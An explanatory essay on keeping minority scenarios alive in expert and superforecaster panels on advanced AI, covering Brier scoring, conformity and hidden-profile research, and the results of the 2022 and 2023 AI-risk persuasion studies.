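# Keeping Divergent Scenarios Alive in Group Forecasting about Advanced AI

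## What it means to keep a scenario alive

Group forecasting means asking several forecasters how likely a future event is and combining their answers into one estimate or report. Governments and research institutes now use it to think about advanced AI, meaning systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. The forecasters form a panel, which may consist of people, AI systems or both. Panels on AI usually include domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and superforecasters, generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The largest early example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions ranging from AI test scores to threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes its first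 results.

Panels on AI rarely agree. Most members may think a scenario very unlikely while a few consider it a serious possibility, and the group's final number and summary can give no sign of the minority view. Often this does no harm, because the minority was wrong, but occasionally the scenario they took seriously was the one a planner most needed to hear about. Panel organizers want to keep such scenarios in view without making the forecasts worse. To do that, it helps to define exactly what makes a forecast good.

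### Probabilities and scores

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. Nobody can judge that number from a single outcome, since rain is compatible with a forecast of 60% and with one of 90%. But as Höltgen explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), about 60 of 100 events given 60% should occur, and about 90 of 100 events given 90%. Forecasts that match frequencies are called calibrated. Höltgen's own definition is broader and requires the forecasts for a set of events to add up to the number of events that happen. If a panel gives four events 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the sum is 1, so the panel is calibrated on that set if exactly one of the four occurs, no matter which.

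The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Once the outcome is known, the organisers resolve each question by a stated rule. They then square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and average the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

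Calibration alone is not enough, because a calibrated forecaster can score worse than a badly calibrated one. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses the example of a town where it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it does rain on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25 (lower is better). If we add a third forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, that forecaster is badly calibrated, because it always rains on the 75% days, but still scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who says 50%.

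The Brier score is the sum of two parts, both calculated by sorting the days into bins, one for each probability of rain that the forecaster uses. The calibration part is the average squared gap between a bin's probability and the frequency of rain in that bin. The other part, which Foster and Hart call refinement, is the average variance within the bins, and it is small when the forecaster has grouped wet days with wet days and dry days with dry ones. Grouping days this way takes knowledge of the weather, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a mechanical procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts without that knowledge, whatever the weather does.

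A panel that always states the base rate, the frequency with which events of that kind happen, is like the forecaster who says 50% every day. Suppose planners follow 200 possible developments, of which 10 come true. A panel that gives each of them 5% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), but its forecasts don't help the planners tell which developments are more likely. A second panel gives 40% to 20 of the developments, of which 8 happen, and 1% to the other 180, of which 2 happen. It is also close to calibrated, and it scores about 0.034. Beating the base rate is the minimum, and *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the base-rate score as the benchmark that a useful forecast should fall below. Still, the second panel gave only 1% to 2 of the 10 developments that came true, and doing so was not a mistake.

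### Scenarios and minority scenarios

A scenario is a described course of events. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, contains five. They range from Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to Take-Off, in which AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The Office deliberately did not assess how likely each one is. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They find the evidence too thin to discount any of them and also choose not to assign probabilities.

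Before forecasters can give a scenario a probability, they need to turn it into a question with a date and a rule for resolving it. "AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030" has a date but still needs a precise resolution rule. One panel member might give it 10% and another 30%. The probabilities for a list of scenarios need not add up to 100%. The five British scenarios, for instance, are not mutually exclusive, and the future could contain parts of several.

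A minority scenario is one that most of the panel thinks unlikely and some members think substantially more likely. For example, a panel of ten might be asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe, under a definition and by a date that all ten accept. Eight members say 1% and two say 40%. If the date passes without a catastrophe, each of the eight gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and each of the two gets 0.16, where lower is better. If the catastrophe happens, the scores are 0.9801 for each of the eight and 0.36 for each of the two.

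Both groups may be wrong. Suppose that catastrophes of this sort would happen one time in ten. The eight members who said 1% would then have understated the danger tenfold, but they would still have a better expected score than the two who said 40%, because 1% is closer to 10%. The two would score better only if the true frequency were above 20.5%, halfway between the forecasts. So the panel can have excellent reasons to keep considering the catastrophe without having any reason to adopt the 40% forecast.

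Real panels have split more widely than this. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. Such gaps can also last. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts.

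### Three aims that people confuse

Someone who asks a panel to keep a scenario alive may want it to stay on the list of things to prepare for. This requires believing only that it could happen. American law requires insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such exercise, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind speed specified. An insurer can complete the estimate while thinking the attack extremely unlikely. Similarly, defence planners argue about the probability of a contingency but do not wait for agreement before developing a response, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND.

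Another aim is to keep the arguments on record. A probability is a poor substitute for them, as Lohn illustrates with a six-sided die. If you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, the evidence for a star covers one side in six, the evidence against covers two, and the other three are unknown. Going by the visible sides, you would put the chance of a star at one in three. You would give the same answer if you had seen all six sides and found two stars, although you would then know far more.

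Lohn applies this to the 250-fold gap. If a probability reflects only the balance of evidence for and against, the sceptics and the concerned group could see the same very small amount of evidence for catastrophe and still give very different forecasts. The sceptics would also believe they had strong evidence against it, while the concerned group would believe that hardly anyone knew anything. Nobody asked the two groups these questions, so this is only a possibility. But a planner would respond differently to "we have good reason to think this will not happen" and "we have no idea", and cannot tell from a probability alone which one a forecaster means.

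The remaining aim is to give the scenario a higher probability. This is the only aim that changes the forecast, and the change needs evidence like any other. If the right probability for a scenario is 5% but the panel reports 20% to get readers' attention, its expected Brier score on that question worsens from 0.0475 to 0.07. The panel can use the list and the record to draw attention to the scenario without making the forecast less accurate.

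By the same arithmetic, if the panel lowers the 5% to 1%, its expected score worsens only from 0.0475 to 0.0491. Few organisers would notice a difference of 0.0016 in a tournament of ordinary length. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a panel has treated its unlikely scenarios properly.

Nor can anyone settle the matter by waiting to see whether the scenario comes true. A scenario that rightly gets 5% fails to happen 19 times in 20. Suppose that a planner cannot decide whether 5% or 1% was the better figure and thinks the two equally credible. After the scenario fails to happen, the credence in 5% should fall from 50% to about 49%. Even with twenty unrelated scenarios, each rightly at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of them occurs. To drop a scenario because "it didn't happen" is to read a great deal into very little. (The excuse has limits. Someone who has given 40% to a long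 series of catastrophes, none of which arrived, cannot go on using it.)

### Where scenarios get lost

A scenario can disappear before forecasting begins because nobody raises it. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Forecasters can assign probabilities only to the first two groups. Carpenter and colleagues partly blame the "Lucretius problem", their term for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. Scenarios also disappear because a list has to be short enough to use. For the 2023 version of its scenarios, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, cut them to 13 by removing the incoherent or implausible ones, and had experts vote for the final five. The experts sensibly looked for variety and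 information, but their vote still removed eight coherent futures.

A scenario that does reach the panel can still drop out of the discussion. In the panel of ten, the two members who forecast 40% may see that eight colleagues forecast 1% and say nothing, or lower their forecasts to 5% without having heard an argument. They may also lower them because they heard a good argument. Observers can't tell these two cases apart unless the organisers collected blind judgements, which are forecasts that members record before they see anyone else's.

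Finally, a scenario can survive the discussion but be lost when the group combines its forecasts or writes them up. Pooling, which uses a formula to combine several forecasts into one, can hide the disagreement. The median of the ten forecasts is 1%, the same as a unanimous panel would have produced. An editor can then remove the scenario from the report by cutting the dissenters' paragraph for length.

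### Why advanced AI is a hard case

Forecasters of advanced AI may wait decades to learn whether their forecasts were any good, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 2022 tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next batch resolves in 2030. The institute also runs a standing panel, which it asked in spring 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People who forecast human extinction can never be rewarded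 for being right, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts.

Organisers can ask about next year instead, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that questions which resolve quickly are of debatable relevance to the long-run danger, and that the clearly relevant questions are hard to resolve rigorously.

Precedents are scarce as well. A forecaster of elections can count past elections, but AGI would be a one-time event, so it has no base rate. In Lohn's terms, the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from randomness. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

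The remaining check is calibration on nearer questions, and it is unclear how much this reveals about the distant ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will reach a given test score next year but poorly calibrated on when machines will equal people. The 2022 tournament gives this worry some support, since the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. This is an early result based on 38 questions, and testing small probabilities takes far more data. If a panel gave 1% to each of 38 unrelated events whose true probability was 5%, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that none of them happened and the panel looked faultless.

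## How discussion silences minority views, and when it improves forecasts

It may take decades to score a panel's forecasts about advanced AI, so most of the evidence on whether discussion helps or harms forecasts comes from experiments with known answers, in which people compared the lengths of lines, guessed the contents of an urn or chose an airline pilot. Researchers could see who started with the right answer and what happened to that answer in the group, though the percentages shouldn't be expected to carry over to a panel of AI experts.

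### Conformity

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated one student among about eight others who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone almost never made mistakes, but Asch's participants went along with the wrong answer on 37% of those 12 trials.

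*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments of this kind, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average rate of conformity was 29%, with a range from 0% to 60%. In the American studies, conformity had fallen since the 1950s. It was higher when the majority was larger and when the wrong answer was closer to the right one, and lower when the majority came from another social group. The difficulty of spotting a wrong answer also makes a panel on AI vulnerable to conformity, since its members cannot check the majority's forecast by looking, as participants could with the lines.

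The usual explanation for conformity is that people go along with the majority in public but privately keep their own opinion. If so, participants should conform less when the majority can't see their answers. Bond and Smith expected this but did not find it, although only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers. Paying participants for correct answers reduced conformity but did not eliminate it in Franzen and Mader's 2023 repeat of Asch's experiment, which FORRT's open textbook chapter *Conformity* discusses. Participants erred on 33% of the trials without this payment and on 25% with it.

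In all the experiments Bond and Smith combined, the participant faced a unanimous majority alone. When Asch gave the participant one ally who answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of their former level. So in the earlier panel of ten, where eight members say 1% and two say 40%, the two are in a much better position than a single dissenter would be, provided each knows about the other. Having already taken a position also helps. Macmillan's *Conformity*, another textbook chapter, lists the lack of a prior commitment to a different view among the conditions that make people conform.

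### Cascades

A forecaster can also reasonably follow the others because they probably know something. Anderson and Holt tested this in 1997 with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants took turns drawing a ball from it in private, putting it back and guessing which urn it was. They heard the earlier guesses but didn't see the earlier draws, and they earned money for a correct guess.

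Suppose the first two participants both guess the light urn, and the third draws a dark ball. Two light draws and one dark draw make the light urn twice as likely as the other, so the third participant should guess light too, and so should everyone after that, whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade, because the later guesses add no new information. Anderson and Holt's participants formed cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made one possible.

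Even if all participants reason correctly, and trust their own draw when the evidence is tied, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn because of unlucky early draws. If 21 participants showed one another their draws instead, the majority colour would indicate the wrong urn only about one time in eighteen.

Real people seem to copy less than the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether participants updated their probabilities correctly. The rule "follow your own signal" predicted their guesses much better than correct updating did. Participants who follow this rule sometimes lose money, but they help the group because each of them reveals a signal that a cascade would have hidden.

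The urn example also shows why it matters what panel members announce. If participants stated probabilities instead of naming an urn, the third would say 67% for the light urn after drawing a dark ball and 89% after drawing a light one. The fourth could then work out which ball the third had drawn, and no information would be lost. This works less well in a real panel, because a member who sees five colleagues at 1% doesn't know whether they have five separate reasons, share one reason they all read in the same report, or are just following one another.

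### Hidden profiles

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three jurors who all know the same two facts incriminating a suspect. Each juror also knows one exonerating fact that the other two do not. Each therefore sees two facts against the suspect and one in favour, so they would vote to convict, although together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones. Psychologists call such a distribution of facts a hidden profile. Discussion can correct the verdict, but only if the jurors mention the facts that they alone know.

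Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive attributes against four for each rival. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. The other groups were given a hidden profile, in which each member read only two of A's positive attributes but the four members together had all eight. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had told everyone that other members might have different information. Groups mostly chose whichever candidate had the most support at the start. In the 25 groups where three members initially favoured one candidate and the fourth favoured another, the fourth member's candidate never won.

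One cause is that a fact known to fewer members has fewer chances of being mentioned. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A panel of ten will hear a fact that all ten know 97% of the time, but a fact that only one member knows just 30% of the time. Members' preferences make this worse. *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) explains that people mainly mention information that supports the view they already hold, and that once they agree, they see little point in exchanging more.

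The failure is large and hard to correct. Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Groups that brought out more of their members' unique information also tended to decide better, with a correlation of 0.56. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, most groups still chose an inferior option even though members were paid to find the best one. Greitemeyer and his co-authors list other attempts that failed, such as asking members to collect all the facts before stating a preference, or holding them accountable for the decision.

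In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, changing what groups believed about their task did reduce the bias. Students discussed a murder mystery, and groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve it neglected unshared clues less than groups that believed they could only make a judgement. An organiser can't honestly tell a panel on AGI that its members have enough evidence to find the answer.

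Discussion can sideline a minority scenario when only one member knows the evidence for it. A member may give rapid progress a 40% probability because of something she has seen in her own laboratory, while her colleagues all give it 1% based on the same three published papers. The panel will spend most of its time discussing the papers rather than her evidence.

### Polarisation

Discussion often pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a 1969 study, Moscovici and Zavalloni asked French students to discuss Charles de Gaulle and Americans. The students mostly admired de Gaulle and had a mostly unfavourable view of Americans, and after the discussions they held both views more strongly.

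The shift can be justified. Stasser and Titus give the example of a group of three choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and the same four for A, and each member also knows a different one of the other three facts for A. Each therefore starts with a slight preference for A, five facts to four. If they share everything they know, all three will have seven facts for A and four for B, and they should prefer A more strongly than before.

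But groups also polarise without learning anything. In some of the student election groups, every member had read everything, so discussion could at most remind them of details. Support for the best candidate in these groups still rose from 67% to 85%. In the hidden-profile groups designed to favour candidate B, who was not the best choice, support for B rose by a similar amount, from 61% to 75%.

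When a panel's average falls from 10% to 3% after a discussion, the organiser therefore can't tell from the numbers whether the members pooled good evidence or just became surer of what they already thought. It helps to know which facts raised in the discussion were new to some members.

### Groupthink

The most famous account of group failure is groupthink. William H. Whyte coined the word in 1952, and the Yale psychologist Irving Janis built a theory around it in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, Janis's two main cases were the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

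Janis's model starts with a cohesive group, whose members like one another and value belonging to it. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who promotes a favourite plan, lacks a methodical way of comparing options or consists of people with similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the danger, especially when the members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's. They then begin to want agreement more than a realistic appraisal.

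*Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (1998) lists the symptoms of groupthink. Members believe the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, and stereotype outsiders. They censor their own doubts, and some act as "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the others. Janis's list also includes pressure on dissenters and a false belief that everyone agrees. The group then considers too few alternatives, searches poorly for information, and neglects the risks of its preferred plan.

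If Janis was right, an organiser should worry mainly about close-knit panels under stress, but the evidence for this is weak. According to an article in The Psychologist, Janis relied on case studies and seems to have found experiments sterile and artificial. Case studies of disasters are weak evidence because the person looking for symptoms of groupthink already knows the outcome.

In 1992, Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having raters read historical accounts of government decisions and describe each group by sorting a standard set of statements. The descriptions largely agreed with Janis's own account of his cases, which supported his description of the symptoms. Of the causes he proposed, faults in how a group was organised and ran its meetings predicted the symptoms, but cohesion and stress did not. Careful deliberation did not guarantee success. American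 policymakers showed many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink before the deadly operation to free the crew of the *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran in 1980.

Janis's groupthink theory has been cited far more than it has been tested. *Beyond Fiasco* counted more than 700 citations of his work between January 1989 and June 1992. Esser's 1998 review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found only tens of empirical studies, and an earlier review had concluded that most of them supported the theory only in part. Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011) reported that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

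Baron argued in 2005 that the symptoms of groupthink occur almost everywhere, including in temporary groups of strangers under no particular stress. In his view it is enough that members identify with the group to some degree, that the group has a recognisable norm and that members are unsure of their own judgement. An online panel of experts who have never met can easily meet all three conditions, particularly on a question such as the date of AGI. So organisers gain little from asking whether their panel is too friendly and, on Tetlock and Peterson's evidence, should look at its procedures instead.

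### When influence helps

Members of a forecasting panel often see one another's numbers without any discussion. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied this in 2011 with 144 students in Zurich, who worked in groups of twelve. The students estimated quantities such as crime figures, giving five estimates of each, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the group's average, some saw every individual estimate and some saw nothing. Among students who saw other people's estimates, individual estimates moved closer together and confidence rose, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate.

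The same thing could happen to the panel of ten, whose mean forecast is 8.8%. If all ten members move to 8.8% after seeing it, the mean and its Brier score stay the same, but nobody reading the second round can tell that two members had taken the scenario seriously. If the two fall to 5% and the other eight don't move, the mean drops to 1.8% without anyone having offered an argument.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola got a more encouraging result in 2017, when they placed 1,360 people in online groups of 40 and again showed them only numbers. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the estimates of four others. In the centralised groups, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. The average estimate of the decentralised groups became more accurate over the rounds, while the centralised groups moved towards the central person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

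The gain arose because people with accurate estimates revised them less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people start at 95 and 55, averaging 75. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second and the second moves half of the way towards the first, they end at 91 and 75, and the average rises to 83. If the first instead moves half of the way and the second a tenth, they end at 75 and 59, and the average falls to 67. Social influence gives more weight to people who revise less, so it helps when they revise less because they know more.

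People also need some idea of who knows more. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments in which two people judged faint visual signals together. Pairs did better than their better member would have done alone when the two had similar ability, but worse when their abilities were very different.

Conversation can convey some of the information that numerical estimates alone omit. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires factual questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants answered alone, then debated some of the questions in groups of five until they agreed on an answer. Averaging the answers of only four groups gave a better estimate than averaging thousands of the initial individual answers. Since the groups did not hear one another, a bad argument in one could not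 spread to the rest.

The best evidence on actual forecasting comes from a two-year geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams whose members shared information and explained their reasoning. The teams were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. In the second year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams, which improved further.

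Groups can improve their estimates without exchanging reasons, as Becker's participants did after seeing only numbers. Lorenz found no such gain in Zurich. The difference may lie in the structure of the networks, but Lorenz had only twelve groups and could have missed a small gain. A clearer common feature of the successful experiments is that no single person or early opinion dominated. Becker's and Navajas's participants also recorded an estimate before they saw anyone else's, but so did the students in Zurich. This step therefore protects the original opinions but doesn't guarantee that later ones will be better. Reasons probably matter most when members hold different facts, because people can't learn from a number alone which fact they are missing.

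Distant questions about AI lack some of these advantages. The geopolitical questions mostly resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and researchers could see whom to promote. Nobody knows which members of a panel on AGI should hold to their forecasts when others disagree. Their confidence is a poor guide to this if it comes from having read the same papers as everyone else.

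Influence among panel members usually narrows the spread of forecasts, even when it improves the average. A panel can become more accurate over a hundred questions and still lose the one minority scenario its readers needed to hear about. Organisers can preserve that scenario without losing the added accuracy if they keep the first-round forecasts alongside the final ones.

### Disagreement before discussion

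Stasser and Titus hoped that groups would solve hidden profiles more often if members disagreed at the start. They gave half of each group information that favoured candidate B and the other half information that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups in which everyone's information favoured B. The groups had not divided as neatly as the design intended, but for years few researchers followed up the idea.

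Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, ran another hidden-profile experiment, this time forming groups according to members' actual preferences. Groups of three students had to choose one of four applicants for an airline pilot job. The best applicant had seven positive attributes and three negative ones, and each of the others had four positive and six negative. But each student saw only some of these attributes. To each student, the best applicant appeared to have three positive and three negative attributes, and each of the others appeared to have four positive and two negative.

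The students chose a favourite in private before they met. The experimenters then put together groups that agreed on a wrong applicant, groups that disagreed but had no supporter of the right one, and groups in which one member did support the right one. Other groups received all the information from the start. The analysis covers 135 groups:

| Group before discussion | Groups that chose the best applicant |
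|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong applicant | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row matters most for a panel, because nobody in those groups had the right answer and they still did better than the groups that agreed. Disagreement made them work harder. On average, groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available information, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Members of one unanimous group told one another whom they preferred, found that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any of the information. It made little difference whether one member dissented from the other two or all three disagreed.

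The comparison between 7% and 26% is based on few groups and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.044). The 62% is hard to interpret because the experimenters could not randomly assign students to prefer the right applicant, and those who saw through the misleading information may also have been better at arguing. All the groups knew there was a clearly best applicant, had to reach a unanimous decision and could win a prize for getting it right. Forecasters arguing about AI have no assurance that the evidence will settle the matter.

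Still, the experiment gives an organiser a reason to welcome dissenters who may well be wrong. Even if the two members who say 40% are wrong, they may prompt the other eight to mention facts that would otherwise never have come up, and the panel may settle on a more accurate forecast, such as 3% or 15%. This can only happen if the members disagree, and know they do, before they start looking for a consensus. Formal procedures such as Delphi and devil's advocacy are meant to produce some of the same effect. In Delphi, members revise anonymous forecasts over several rounds. In devil's advocacy, someone deliberately argues against the prevailing view, whereas the dissenters in the pilot experiment believed what they said.

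## What happened when forecasters who disagreed about AI risk tried to persuade each other

In 2022 and again in 2023, researchers brought together forecasters who disagreed about the dangers of AI. Each time, the forecasters argued for weeks and almost nobody changed sides. They were much more stubborn than the participants in Asch's experiments, who often gave way to a majority that was plainly wrong. The minority scenarios survived the discussion, which might relieve an organiser who fears conformity, but neither side seems to have learned much from the other. It would help to know what could bring careful forecasters closer together if argument can't.

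### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked people to express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. Participants would forecast threats from AI, biology, climate change and nuclear war over periods from under three years to more than thirty. They would also work in teams to write explanations intended to change other people's minds.

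*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two figures are probably swapped, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI. The experts came from several fields, and only 27 of the 71 who answered that question specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. In the second stage, superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In the third, the two groups discussed them in mixed teams. In the last stage, participants read what another team had written and could revise their forecasts again.

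Rewarding good forecasts was difficult because some questions would not resolve until 2100. For questions that would resolve by 2030, the organisers used an ordinary scoring rule. For distant ones they used reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues had proposed in March 2022 and which rewards people for correctly predicting other forecasters' judgements. The organisers also gave bonuses to participants who predicted the others well and wrote persuasive explanations. Reciprocal scoring could suppress minority scenarios, because forecasters who are paid for guessing the median have a reason to give it as their own forecast. Organisers can reduce that risk by asking separately what forecasters believe and what they expect others to say, and rewarding only the second answer.

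The table gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts in the two AI rows are the AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

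The figures for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which also reports that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. The little convergence on AI came from the specialists, while the superforecasters became a little more sceptical as the debate went on.

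Some readers blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he thought people were underrating AI, because he had forgotten that intelligent people still believed recent progress was mostly hype.

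Other participants complained about the format in comments on the announcement. One said that no conversation in a comment thread had ever changed his mind, and that he kept wanting to set up calls. Another, whose teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames", often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. A commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the people best placed to explain the case for concern were also the most likely to leave.

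### The collaboration of 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up study designed partly to test these complaints. The 250-fold gap that Lohn discusses comes from this study. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change each side's mind.

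The organisers chose eleven sceptics and eleven people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and gave good reasons. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers expected all of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a broader search.

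All 22 participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The two groups had eight weeks to try to persuade each other. The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with outside specialists, including one from DeepMind. The groups argued in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators joined about 35 of the calls. The median sceptic worked 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

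| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic's final forecast was just below that of the least worried member of the concerned group. The sceptics did not generally become more concerned, since their median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but mostly for reasons other than a sceptic's persuasion. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown quickly after the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because he now thought a slowdown in AI research was more likely.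 Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

### Four explanations for the stalemate

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two sides had simply misunderstood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, killing everybody is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics could likewise explain why the others feared rapid progress in a technology that nobody knows how to control. They also credited the concerned group, which thought the danger was likely, with an argument it rarely made, that people should take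 precautions against an extreme danger even if it is unlikely.

This makes simple misunderstanding a poor explanation of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against it "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" fits better, because someone can list an opponent's arguments without seeing why they convince anyone, and some participants still felt the other group had misunderstood them.

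Another possibility was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. Participants produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which resolve by 2030. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer to even one of the best questions would remove only about 5% of their disagreement in expectation. This is partly because a forecaster's present probability has to equal the average of their possible future forecasts, so someone who says 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%.

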